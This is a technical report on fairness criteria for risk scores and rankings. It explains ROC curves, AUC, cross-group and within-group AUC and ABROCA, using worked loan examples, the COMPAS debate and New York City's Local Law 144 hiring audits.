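# Fairness criteria for risk scores and rankings beyond fixed-threshold error rates

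## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A risk score is a number that a statistical model gives a person or an item to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as police arresting a defendant again, a borrower repaying a loan, a patient having a disease or a user clicking on a video. Courts, banks, hospitals and online platforms use these scores to make decisions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field that draws on computer science, statistics and law, have proposed dozens of criteria for deciding whether a score works worse for some groups of people than for others. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, traces similar criteria to work on educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

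The best-known fairness criteria concern yes-or-no decisions. An analyst fixes a threshold, treats everyone above it as a yes, and compares how often each kind of mistake occurs in each group. Reporters at ProPublica did this in 2016 for COMPAS, a tool that estimates American defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied partly that the score ranked people about equally accurately within each racial group. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, pointed out that measuring ranking accuracy within each group leaves out every comparison between people from different groups. The criteria in this report apply to the score itself. Some compare pairs of people, others areas under a curve, and others whole curves.

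### From a score to a decision

Turning a score into a decision requires a rule. The simplest rule is a threshold, where the bank lends to everyone who scores above 65 and refuses the rest. In practice, the use of scores is often more complicated. In bail and sentencing, a judge sees the score and makes the decision. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, note that many risk tools have several thresholds, each tied to a different level of intervention. Lenders also use scores to set interest rates, so the difference between an 80 and a 90 matters even when both applicants get the loan. A hospital that triages by score works down a list until the beds run out, so the cutoff varies with the number of beds. A recommendation system puts the highest-scored items at the top of the screen and may have no threshold. For online advertising, Kleinberg, Mullainathan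 and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe the estimate of a user's interest as one input to a larger platform that chooses the ad.

Even a bank that uses a single threshold will change it. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) uses as its motivating example a lender that must choose its score before it knows how cautious it will want to be. Suppose the score is the true probability *p* that an applicant repays, and a default costs the bank six times what a repaid loan earns, the ratio used in the credit example in *Classification*. A loan makes money on average when *p* exceeds 6(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If the loss falls to three times the gain, the threshold drops to 0.75, and the bank lends to applicants it previously refused even though their scores haven't changed.

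### Ten applicants and four rates

The table below lists ten invented loan applicants from two groups, *a* and *b*, with scores out of 100. We will use the last two columns to draw the curve.

| Score | Group | Outcome | False positive rate with the threshold just below this score | True positive rate at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | *b* | repaid | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90 | *b* | repaid | 0 | 0.4 |
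| 80 | *b* | defaulted | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 75 | *a* | repaid | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 70 | *b* | repaid | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 70 | *b* | defaulted | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 | *a* | defaulted | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50 | *a* | repaid | 0.6 | 1 |
| 40 | *a* | defaulted | 0.8 | 1 |
| 20 | *a* | defaulted | 1 | 1 |

A positive is a case whose true outcome means it should rank higher, and a negative is a case that should rank lower. Here the positives are the five people who repaid and the negatives are the five who defaulted. Put the threshold at 65 and the bank lends to six people. Four of them repay (true positives) and two default (false positives). Among the four it turns away, one would have repaid (a false negative) and three would have defaulted (true negatives). Analysts call this two-by-two count a confusion matrix, and they read four rates from it:

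- The true positive rate is the share of positives above the threshold: 4 of 5, or 0.8.
- The false negative rate is the share of positives the threshold shuts out: 1 of 5, or 0.2.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives above the threshold: 2 of 5, or 0.4.
- The true negative rate is the share of negatives below it: 3 of 5, or 0.6.

The true positive and false negative rates always sum to 1, and so do the false positive and true negative rates, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate determine the other two.

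Authors disagree about which outcome to call "positive". *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the word for the advantaged outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan. Kallus and Zhou also use it for the beneficial outcome, so in their analysis of COMPAS the positive is the defendant who does not reoffend. For Kleinberg and colleagues, the positive in a criminal case is the defendant whom police arrest again, and Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reserve "yes" for the event that the decision-maker wants to avoid. Here, the positive is whatever should rank higher, so it depends on the direction of the score. If a bail score puts the riskiest defendants on top, a new arrest is the positive. Swapping the labels turns every false positive into a false negative, so anyone who compares the error rates in two analyses of the same data first has to check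 which outcome each analysis calls positive.

The outcome also needs a definition. In the Federal Reserve's credit data on 174,047 people, which *Classification* analyses, a borrower counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days late on at least one account, or after getting a new public record or collection account. A different cut-off would change the recorded outcome for some people.

### The four score distributions

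Two groups and two outcomes divide the ten applicants into four lists of scores:

- positives of group *a*: 75, 50
- negatives of group *a*: 60, 40, 20
- positives of group *b*: 95, 90, 70
- negatives of group *b*: 80, 70

With thousands of people, each list becomes a distribution, and nearly every fairness criterion for a score compares some of these four distributions with others. An error rate at a threshold is the share of one distribution that falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A pairwise criterion measures how often, when one person is drawn from each of two distributions, the person who should score higher does.

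The lists don't show how many people each one represents. A group's base rate is its share of positives, which is 2 in 5 for group *a* and 3 in 5 for group *b*.

### Building the curve

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies over all the scores. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal processing.

With a threshold above 95, nobody gets a loan, so both rates are 0 and the curve begins at (0, 0). Lowering the threshold past 95 admits the first repayer, which raises the true positive rate to 0.2. The applicant at 90 raises it to 0.4. The defaulter at 80 moves the curve right, to a false positive rate of 0.2. Each repayer moves the curve up by a fifth, and each defaulter moves it right by a fifth. A repayer and a defaulter both score 70, so no threshold can separate them, and the curve runs diagonally from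 (0.2, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.8). Once the threshold drops below 20, everyone gets a loan and the curve ends at (1, 1).

A perfect score would rank all five repayers above everyone else. Its curve would rise straight to the top left corner and then run along the upper edge. Random scores produce a curve close to the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

### The area, twice

The AUC is the area under this curve. We can measure it by cutting the square into five columns, each 0.2 wide, one for each defaulter. The curve's average heights in these columns, from left to right, are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 1 and 1. The 0.7 is the height at the middle of the diagonal stretch. The heights sum to 3.9, so the AUC is 3.9 × 0.2 = 0.78.

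Counting pairs gives the same number without the curve. Five repayers and five defaulters make 25 pairs with one of each. A pair earns 1 point if the repayer has the higher score, half a point for a tie, and nothing if the defaulter's is higher. The repayers at 95 and 90 outscore all five defaulters and earn 5 points each. The one at 75 outscores four, for 4 points. The one at 70 outscores three and ties with one, for 3.5, and the one at 50 outscores two, for 2. The total is 19.5 points out of 25, or 0.78.

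The agreement is no accident. Each column belongs to one defaulter, and the height of the curve over it is the share of repayers who outscore that defaulter, with the diagonal supplying the half point for a tie. Averaging those heights over the defaulters is the same sum as counting pairs. Hence, if S₊ is the score of a random positive and S₋ the score of a random negative,

AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋).

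An AUC of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative, and ½ is what random scores achieve on average.

Medical statisticians made this reading of the area familiar. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) applied it to brain scans of 109 patients, which a single reader had rated on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 51 patients with disease with each of the 58 without gave 2,958 pairs, of which 310 were ties. With one point for each correctly ordered pair and half a point for each tie, the total was 2,642 points, or 0.893 of the maximum. The area under the curve drawn with straight lines was also 0.893. A smooth curve, fitted on the assumption of two bell-shaped distributions, gave 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarseness of the five-step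 scale. The equality between the area and the share of points holds whatever the shape of the distributions.

### What leaves the AUC unchanged

Squaring every score in the table keeps the ten applicants in the same order. The 95 becomes 9,025 and the 20 becomes 400. A threshold of 65 becomes 4,225, with the same six people above it. The ROC curve doesn't change, every pair has the same winner, and the AUC is still 0.78. The same holds for any change that preserves the order and the ties, as *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) states for strictly increasing transformations. So nobody can work back from the curve to the scores, a point that Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis also make in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*.

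But the change has to be the same for everyone. Adding 20 points only to the applicants in group *a* keeps the order within each group but changes the order between the groups, and the AUC for all ten applicants rises from 0.78 to 0.80.

Base rates don't affect the AUC either. If each defaulter in the table stood for ten identical people, the share of positives would fall from one half to one eleventh, but the ROC curve would stay the same. Because the AUC requires neither a threshold nor a base rate, analysts often use it to choose a score first and set the threshold later. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object that this practice hides a policy choice about which errors matter more.

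Bipartite ranking is the task of scoring cases so that positives rank above negatives; "bipartite" refers to the two kinds of case. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) measures success by the AUC, with half credit for ties. Unlike a classifier, which predicts each case's label, a ranking model can be useful without assigning labels, provided the order is good. The best possible order ranks cases by their true probability of being positive; no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point.

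### The fairness conditions

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) sorts the prominent criteria into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence requires the score to have the same distribution in every group, whatever the outcomes, and it matters little for rankings judged against outcomes. Separation and sufficiency come up constantly.

A score expressed as a fraction is calibrated within groups if, among the members of each group who receive the score *s*, a share *s* are positive. For example, of the applicants with a score of 0.8, 80% repay in group *a* and 80% repay in group *b*. Sufficiency is slightly weaker, because it requires the share of positives at each score to be the same in every group but not to equal the score. Scores that satisfy sufficiency can be calibrated by replacing each one with the share of positives at that score. Squaring a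 calibrated score would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, so calibration and AUC measure different things.

Separation means that positives have the same score distribution in every group, and so do negatives. The ten applicants' scores are far from separation, since positives average 62.5 in group *a* and 85 in group *b*, and negatives average 40 and 75. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, when base rates differ, an imperfect score that is calibrated within groups cannot equalise both pairs of averages.

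Hardt and colleagues introduced two related terms. One is equalised odds, which for a yes-or-no decision means that the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. For a score, equalised odds is the same as separation, and if a score meets it, the decisions made at every threshold do too. Each group has its own ROC curve, drawn from the scores of its positive and negative cases. When the score meets separation, any given threshold corresponds to the same point on every group's curve.

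Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates, on the reasoning that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. For the ten applicants, a threshold of 45 satisfies equal opportunity, since all the repayers in both groups get loans. It doesn't satisfy equalised odds, because one of three defaulters in group *a* gets a loan and both defaulters in group *b* do. At 65 equal opportunity fails too, because the bank still lends to every repayer in group *b* but to only one of the two in group *a*.

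## What error rates at one threshold leave undetermined

An auditor who checked the ten applicants' scores only at a threshold of 45 would have found that equal opportunity held and missed that it failed at 65.

The general argument against auditing a score at one threshold has two premises. The first is that people apply the score at several thresholds, or at one that the auditor doesn't know or that will change, or they use the order itself to decide who comes first and how much each person gets. The second, a mathematical premise, is that equal error rates at one threshold don't constrain the order of the people who fall on the same side of it. If both premises hold, a score can pass the audit and still rank one group's positives badly.

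Risk scores are not always used with a single fixed threshold. Kallus and Zhou point to criminal justice programmes that match the level of social services to each person's risk of reoffending, and to cities that prioritise repairs and inspections by the risk of failure or contamination. They also expect the harm of a false positive to depend on whether a score directs punishment or help, so two agencies could reasonably set different thresholds for the same score. In hiring, the company that builds the score often doesn't choose the threshold, and a vendor that sells to employers with different thresholds has no single one to audit. NYCLU, a civil liberties organisation in New York, gives the example of one employer who interviews anyone scoring over five and another who considers only candidates scoring nine or above.

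### The pairs that a threshold leaves open

A short calculation makes the mathematical premise exact. Draw a random positive from group *a* and a random negative from group *b*. The chance that the positive has the higher score is the cross-group AUC, which Kallus and Zhou write as xAUC(*a*, *b*). Suppose that, at the audited threshold, the true positive rate in group *a* is *t* and the false positive rate in group *b* is *f*. The pair can then fall in four ways:

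- With probability *t*(1 − *f*), the positive is above the threshold and the negative below it. The order is right.
- With probability (1 − *t*)*f*, the positive is below and the negative above. The order is wrong.
- With probability *tf*, both are above, and the order could be either.
- With probability (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*), both are below, and again the order could be either.

xAUC(*a*, *b*) can take any value from *t*(1 − *f*), if the score orders every same-side pair wrongly, to 1 − (1 − *t*)*f*, if it orders them all correctly. With *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, 48% of pairs must be in the right order and 8% in the wrong order, while the other 44% could be in either order. So xAUC(*a*, *b*) can be anywhere from 0.48, slightly worse than random, to 0.92.

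The range of possible xAUC values depends on the threshold and the score. A very accurate score leaves a narrow range, from about 0.90 to 0.998 when *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05. The range is much wider when the threshold is strict. Suppose an employer's cutoff admits 10% of the good candidates in group *a* and 2% of the poor ones in group *b*. Then xAUC(*a*, *b*) can be anything from 0.098 to 0.982, because both candidates fall below the cutoff in about 88% of pairs. Kallus and Zhou cite a related observation by the computer scientists Corinna Cortes and Mehryar Mohri that scores with the same error rate can have widely different AUCs.

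### A score that passes

The range matters partly because two groups with equal error rates can fall at opposite ends of it. In the next example, each group has 100 applicants who would repay a loan (the positives) and 100 who would default (the negatives). The last four columns give each group's rates with the threshold just below the score in that row.

| Score | Applicants with this score | True positive rate, *a* | True positive rate, *b* | False positive rate, *a* | False positive rate, *b* |
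|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 repayers from *a* | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 20 defaulters from *b* | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 20 defaulters from *a* | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 60 repayers from *b* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 40 repayers from *a* | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 80 defaulters from *b* | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 80 defaulters from *a* | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 repayers from *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

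With the threshold just below 5, the bank lends to 80 people from each group, and 60 of each 80 repay. Equalised odds holds exactly, and the groups also match on every other measure an auditor could calculate from the two confusion matrices, including the share of applicants who get loans and the share of borrowers who repay.

In the ranking, however, *a*'s repayers do better than *b*'s. The 60% of *a*'s repayers who score 8 outrank every defaulter from *b*, and the 40% who score 4 outrank the 80% of *b*'s defaulters who score 3. So xAUC(*a*, *b*) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. In the other direction, the 60% of *b*'s repayers who score 5 outrank the 80% of *a*'s defaulters who score 2, and the rest of *b*'s repayers outrank none of *a*'s defaulters. So xAUC(*b*, *a*) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the bank's funds shrink and it can make only 80 loans, it lends to 60 people from *a*, who all repay, and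 20 from *b*, who all default, so none of *b*'s 100 repayers gets a loan.

This score ranks *b*'s own repayers and defaulters slightly worse than random, so a bank might never deploy it, but the same gap can appear in a score that ranks people sensibly within each group. One such score keeps the same people above and below the threshold, giving those above it an 8 in *a* and a 7 in *b*, and those below it a 4 in *a* and a 3 in *b*. Higher scorers are now more likely to repay in both groups, and the within-group AUC is 0.70 in each. The error rates at the threshold haven't changed. The cross-group figures are still 0.92 and 0.48, because each member of *a* scores one point higher than the equally risky members of *b*. A bank with only 80 loans to make would give all of them to *a*.

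### New York's audit at the median

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) sets out one audit procedure for tools that select candidates and another for tools that score them. The audit of a scoring tool uses a single threshold, the median score of the whole sample. It compares categories defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor calculates each category's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median, and divides it by the highest category's rate to get the category's "impact ratio".

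The notice includes a made-up audit of a "culture fit" score. Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, and of 76 women, 44.7% do, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. Among white applicants, 37.5% score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic or Latino applicants, so the white applicants' ratio is 0.58. The law sets no minimum ratio, so neither figure fails. Analysts usually compare the ratios with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

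A scoring rate is calculated without regard to how well anyone would have done the job, so it isn't an error rate. Suppose half of each group scores above the median. In group *a* these are the people who would do the job well, and in group *b* they are the people who would do it badly. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. DCWP's measure therefore leaves even more undetermined than a pair of error rates would. A practical reason to leave outcomes out is that employers don't see how the candidates they reject would have performed.

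The choice of the median drew criticism before the rule took effect in July 2023. The department's first draft compared groups' average scores, and the second compared the share of each group scoring above the median. The London auditing company Holistic AI warned in a comment on the second draft, listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that the new measure could be misleading when scores have two peaks. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), from the same company, developed the objection. In one of its examples, two groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio at the median is 1. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, a cutoff at 60 would admit about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second, a ratio of 0.2. A cutoff at 40 would instead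 favor the first group, admitting about 95% of it and 76% of the second.

Filippi and colleagues then looked for the problem in real hiring data. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, and it passed everyone above 50. Using data on 77,460 candidates, the researchers compared impact ratios at the median score with those at the company's cutoff. They did this by gender and by ethnicity for each model, which gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the same groups, if any, fell below four-fifths at both thresholds. In three, a ratio was below 0.8 at the cutoff but not at the median. With one model, for instance, the ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff. In another of the three, the difference was small, 0.800 against 0.786. In the remaining comparison, the ratio for Asian candidates was 0.799 at the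 median but not below 0.8 at the cutoff. These results come from one company's models, but they show that testing at the median can both miss low ratios and flag ones that don't occur at the actual cutoff, even when that cutoff is close to the middle of the scale.

Published audits have the same weakness. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and called the sample median an "unrealistic" threshold because employers choose their own. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers who use the same tool, so a reader often can't tell how much of the data comes from the employer who posted the audit. Some audit reports gave results for one tool at several thresholds, and in some of those the groups' selection rates changed with the threshold. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that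 auditors measure disparities at every point in the score distribution and that lawmakers consider requiring employers to disclose their thresholds.

Until recently, employers risked little by skipping the audit. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work in December 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes a department with more money and staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools.

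### When a threshold is enough

Error rates at a threshold can still be the right measure. Filippi and colleagues accept that if an employer is going to use one known cutoff, it is better to audit the yes-or-no decisions at that cutoff. If the bank in the table always lends to everyone scoring 5 or more, on the same terms, a repayer with a 5 gets the same loan as a repayer with an 8. The difference between 0.92 and 0.48 affects applicants only if the bank moves the threshold or sets interest rates by score. Kallus and Zhou likewise offer their measure mainly for models whose performance analysts have to summarise without a fixed threshold.

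An auditor who doesn't know the threshold could also check error rates at many thresholds instead of comparing pairs. The thresholds divide the scores into bands, and the order is unknown only for pairs in the same band. If no band holds more than a tenth of group *a*'s positives, at most a tenth of the pairs are unresolved, and the auditor knows xAUC(*a*, *b*) to within 0.1. Nine well-placed thresholds can achieve this when there are few ties. Equal error rates across the groups at every threshold would make xAUC(*a*, *b*) and xAUC(*b*, *a*) equal, but this is a stricter requirement than equal xAUCs.

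Testing many thresholds, however, produces many ratios that need to be summarised. Filippi and colleagues tried two summaries, the average impact ratio over all possible thresholds and the share of thresholds at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They provisionally used 0.8 as the pass mark for both. In the three cases that the median had missed, the share fell below the pass mark every time, but the average did so only once. The average can pass even when the ratio is too low at the threshold the company uses.

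A large cross-group gap also implies a large difference in error rates at some threshold. Replacing *a*'s positives with *b*'s turns xAUC(*a*, *b*) into the within-group AUC of *b*, and then replacing *b*'s negatives with *a*'s gives xAUC(*b*, *a*). The first step changes the figure by the average difference between the groups' true positive rates, taken over thresholds at the scores of *b*'s negatives. The second changes it by the average difference in false positive rates, taken over thresholds at the scores of *b*'s positives. If the two changes add up to 0.44, at least one of them is 0.22 or more, so at some threshold the groups differ by at least 0.22 in one of the two error rates. In the table, an auditor who moved the threshold by one point in either direction would have found a much larger difference. Even a comparison at New York's median would have revealed the gap. If the 400 applicants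 are treated as job candidates, 60% of *a* but only 40% of *b* score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.67. The version with the small head start would pass, because 40% of each group scores above that version's median of 4.

A single threshold was enough to reveal a disparity in COMPAS. ProPublica found it by comparing defendants whom the tool labelled low-risk with everyone else. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the same data and found a cross-group gap that also disfavoured Black defendants. Their measure added an answer to Northpointe's defence.

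Rejecting the single threshold doesn't settle what should replace it. When Kallus and Zhou submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, a reviewer objected that researchers already had a way to test a whole score. They fit a curve relating scores to outcomes in each group and treat a significant difference in slope or intercept as evidence of bias. This method uses no threshold, and with enough data it would detect group *a*'s advantage in the loan example, where an 8 in group *a* means the same 75% chance of repayment as a 7 in group *b*. The reviewer pointed out that the older method had found no bias in COMPAS, while xAUC suggested some.

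## Equal ranking accuracy within each group

An auditor can check a whole score by calculating its AUC separately for each group and comparing the results. The within-group AUC of group *a*, or AUC(*a*), uses only pairs in which both people belong to *a*. The criterion requires AUC(*a*) = AUC(*b*). *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) calls this criterion within-group pairwise equal accuracy.

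The scores for the ten loan applicants come fairly close to meeting this criterion. The positives are again the people who repay. Group *a* has two repayers and three defaulters, which makes six pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with the repayer at 50 ranked below the defaulter at 60, so AUC(*a*) is 5/6, or 0.83. Group *b* also has six pairs. Its repayer at 70 ranks below one defaulter and ties with the other, so AUC(*b*) is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

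A score with equal within-group AUCs ranks the members of each group equally well against one another. Suppose a hospital uses a score to choose whom to scan for a disease, and its AUC for separating patients with the disease from those without it is 0.90 among men and 0.55 among women. Sick women rank barely above healthy ones, so the hospital allocates scans among women almost at random, however many it gives them. Requiring equal AUCs rules out such a score. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports the difference in within-group AUC alongside an equalised odds gap and two measures of calibration error.

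### Accuracy equity and COMPAS

Northpointe used this criterion to defend COMPAS against the charge of unequal error rates in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The company reanalysed the same data and rejected the finding of racial bias outright in its *Response to ProPublica*. In the technical report behind the reply, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan appealed to "accuracy equity", which Kallus and Zhou identify as equal within-group AUCs. They also appealed to calibration and to predictive parity, which requires that the same share of defendants labelled higher-risk reoffend in each group.

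The model that Kallus and Zhou trained on COMPAS data could be defended this way. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so on this criterion alone it served Black defendants slightly better, even though its cross-group errors mainly disadvantaged them.

ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's can both be true of one score. Take an invented risk score on which the positives are defendants whom police arrest again. In group *b*, the negatives' scores follow a bell curve around 40 and the positives' scores one around 50, each with a standard deviation of 10. In group *a*, both curves sit ten points higher, around 50 and 60. For bell-shaped scores with averages μ₊ and μ₋ and standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋,

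AUC = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋) / √(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Both groups have an AUC of Φ(10/√200), or 0.76. Yet a threshold of 50 wrongly flags half of *a*'s negatives and only 16% of *b*'s, while it misses 16% of *a*'s positives and half of *b*'s.

The equal AUCs also don't show whether the ten points are justified. If police rearrest 62% of group *a* and 38% of group *b*, a given score means the same risk in both groups. But if the base rates are equal, members of *a* score ten points higher than equally risky members of *b*. The AUCs are 0.76 in both cases because base rates don't affect them.

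### Adding a constant to one group's scores

The criterion permits a shift of any size, not just ten points. If every score in group *a* of the loan example rises by 80 points, the group's scores run from 100 to 155, and all five of its members rank above everyone in *b*, whose highest score is 95. The defaulter who began with 20, the lowest score of all, now gets a loan before the repayer with 95, but the within-group AUCs are still 0.83 and 0.75.

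A group's AUC stays the same under any change that preserves the order within that group. Among the ten applicants, 13 of the 25 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter include one person from each group, and the criterion excludes these pairs. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) gives this as the reason comparing AUCs across groups can mislead.

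The problem also occurs with less extreme shifts. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) includes simulations of a clinical model whose predicted risks are systematically wrong for some subgroups. The ratio of those subgroups' AUCs to a reference group's stayed near 1 because the errors largely preserved the patients' order.

### Separate lists and unreliable labels

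Within-group AUCs omit comparisons between members of different groups, but this doesn't matter if nobody ranks the groups against each other. Suppose a scholarship fund reserves 50 places for each of two regions and ranks each region's applicants separately. Adding a constant to one region's scores changes nobody's chances. A low AUC in one region matters, because weaker candidates will take some of that region's places. Equal AUCs are a sensible requirement here, though they don't determine how the fund should divide the places between the regions.

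Another reason to use the criterion is that the labels for cross-group pairs may be poor. Narasimhan and colleagues observed that raters are sometimes more accurate and consistent when they compare items from the same group. On a video platform where experts choose what to rate, sports experts rate sports videos and cooking experts rate cooking shows, so the platform gets few good judgements that compare a sports video with a cooking show. Rating habits can also differ between groups. If jazz lovers give only four or five stars while classical critics use the whole scale, a four means different things for the two kinds of music. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that a music service might therefore require equal accuracy within jazz and within country, and leave the order between the genres unconstrained.

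Poor labels are a good reason not to train a model on cross-group pairs. But if the service shows both genres in one list, adding a constant to every jazz track's score still moves country tracks lower in that list, and the service has no reliable labels for detecting the shift.

### ABROCA

Equal AUCs can also miss differences in how well a score sorts each group, because one area can belong to many curves. Suppose two groups each have four repayers (R) and four defaulters (D). From the highest score to the lowest, their orders are:

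- group *a*: R R D D R R D D
- group *b*: D R R R R D D D

In each group, 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so both AUCs are 0.75. If a bank lends to the top two in each group, it gets two repayers from *a* and one from *b*. If it lends to the top five in each group, it gets three from *a* and four from *b*. So the score is more reliable for *a* at strict thresholds and for *b* at lenient ones.

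Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure that catches this, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA. It is the area between the two groups' ROC curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROCₐ(*t*) − ROC_b(*t*)| d*t*,

where ROCₐ(*t*) is the height of *a*'s curve at a false positive rate of *t*. To compute it, an analyst measures the vertical distance between the curves at every false positive rate and averages the distances. In the example, *a*'s curve is 0.5 higher than *b*'s up to a false positive rate of 0.25, and 0.5 lower from there to 0.5. After that, the curves coincide. The first stretch contributes 0.125 and so does the second, for an ABROCA of 0.25. In the plain difference between the AUCs the second contribution is negative, and the two cancel.

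ABROCA counts differences between the ROC curves in either group's favor, so it is never smaller than the gap between the groups' AUCs, and it equals that gap when the curves don't cross. A low value doesn't mean the model is good. Gardner and colleagues note that an analyst could bring ABROCA to zero by adding randomness to one group's predictions, making those predictions less accurate.

ABROCA comes from education research, where schools use dropout predictions to offer students help rather than penalize them, and different kinds of help call for different thresholds. Gardner and colleagues tested five dropout models on 44 large online courses. They trained the models on about 3.1 million students and tested them on 1.1 million from the courses' latest runs. The models used the first three weeks of activity, and the researchers inferred gender from students' names. The average ABROCA between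 men and women ranged from 0.018 to 0.035.

Across all courses and models, ABROCA had almost no correlation with the overall AUC (0.029), so the researchers found no sign that fairness by this measure required giving up accuracy. A classification tree beat logistic regression on both, with an AUC of 0.715 against 0.669 and an ABROCA of 0.028 against 0.035. The lowest ABROCA came from a naive Bayes model with an AUC of only 0.558, but a model that ranks people this poorly overall has little room to rank one group better than another.

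In one business course, the ROC curves for men and women crossed at four points, which Gardner and colleagues describe as thresholds at which the model achieves equalised odds. This is true only if the same threshold produces the crossing point on both curves, and ROC curves don't show thresholds. For the same reason, ABROCA is unaffected by a constant shift in one group's scores. Adding 80 points to every score in one group changes the threshold at each point on its curve, but not the curve itself. In the invented rearrest example, the two groups' curves coincide and ABROCA is zero, although a threshold of 50 wrongly flags half of one group's negatives and 16% of the other's.

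*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contain a real case of this. It audits four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Adaptive learning systems use such models to choose exercises. A positive is a correct answer. The paper's larger dataset held 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from the Eedi platform. ABROCA between students who qualified for free school meals or similar support and those who didn't was 0.018 for three models and 0.023 for the fourth, AKT. The within-group AUCs of the poorer students were lower by the same amounts, to three decimals, so the curves barely crossed and ABROCA added nothing to a comparison of AUCs.

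At a threshold of 0.5, however, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates was about 0.09 for every model. Dang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer ABROCA, since the gap at the threshold didn't distinguish AKT from the other models. But when the two groups' curves are so close together, a gap of 0.09 probably comes mostly from the threshold falling at different points on them, a difference ABROCA is designed to leave out. The poorer students answered 53% of questions correctly and the others 60%, so lower predictions for the poorer students would produce this pattern.

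Dang and colleagues also found that the most accurate model was the most biased. AKT, which estimates the difficulty of each question, had an overall AUC of 0.807, while the others had between 0.757 and 0.765. Removing the difficulty estimates lowered AKT's AUC to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018. The estimates clearly widened the gap, but by only 0.005, while they raised the overall AUC by about 0.04. Poorer students very probably got better predictions from AKT than from any other model, though they gained less than their classmates did.

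The definition of a positive mattered even more in the second dataset, from the Open University. With a pass mark of 40, ABROCA between men and women was 0.032 to 0.039. At 60 it was 0.007 to 0.014 and not statistically significant, and at 70 it was 0.015 to 0.019. Small samples can also inflate ABROCA by chance. Borchers and Baker (2024) examined this problem in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*.

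### Why some groups are easier to sort

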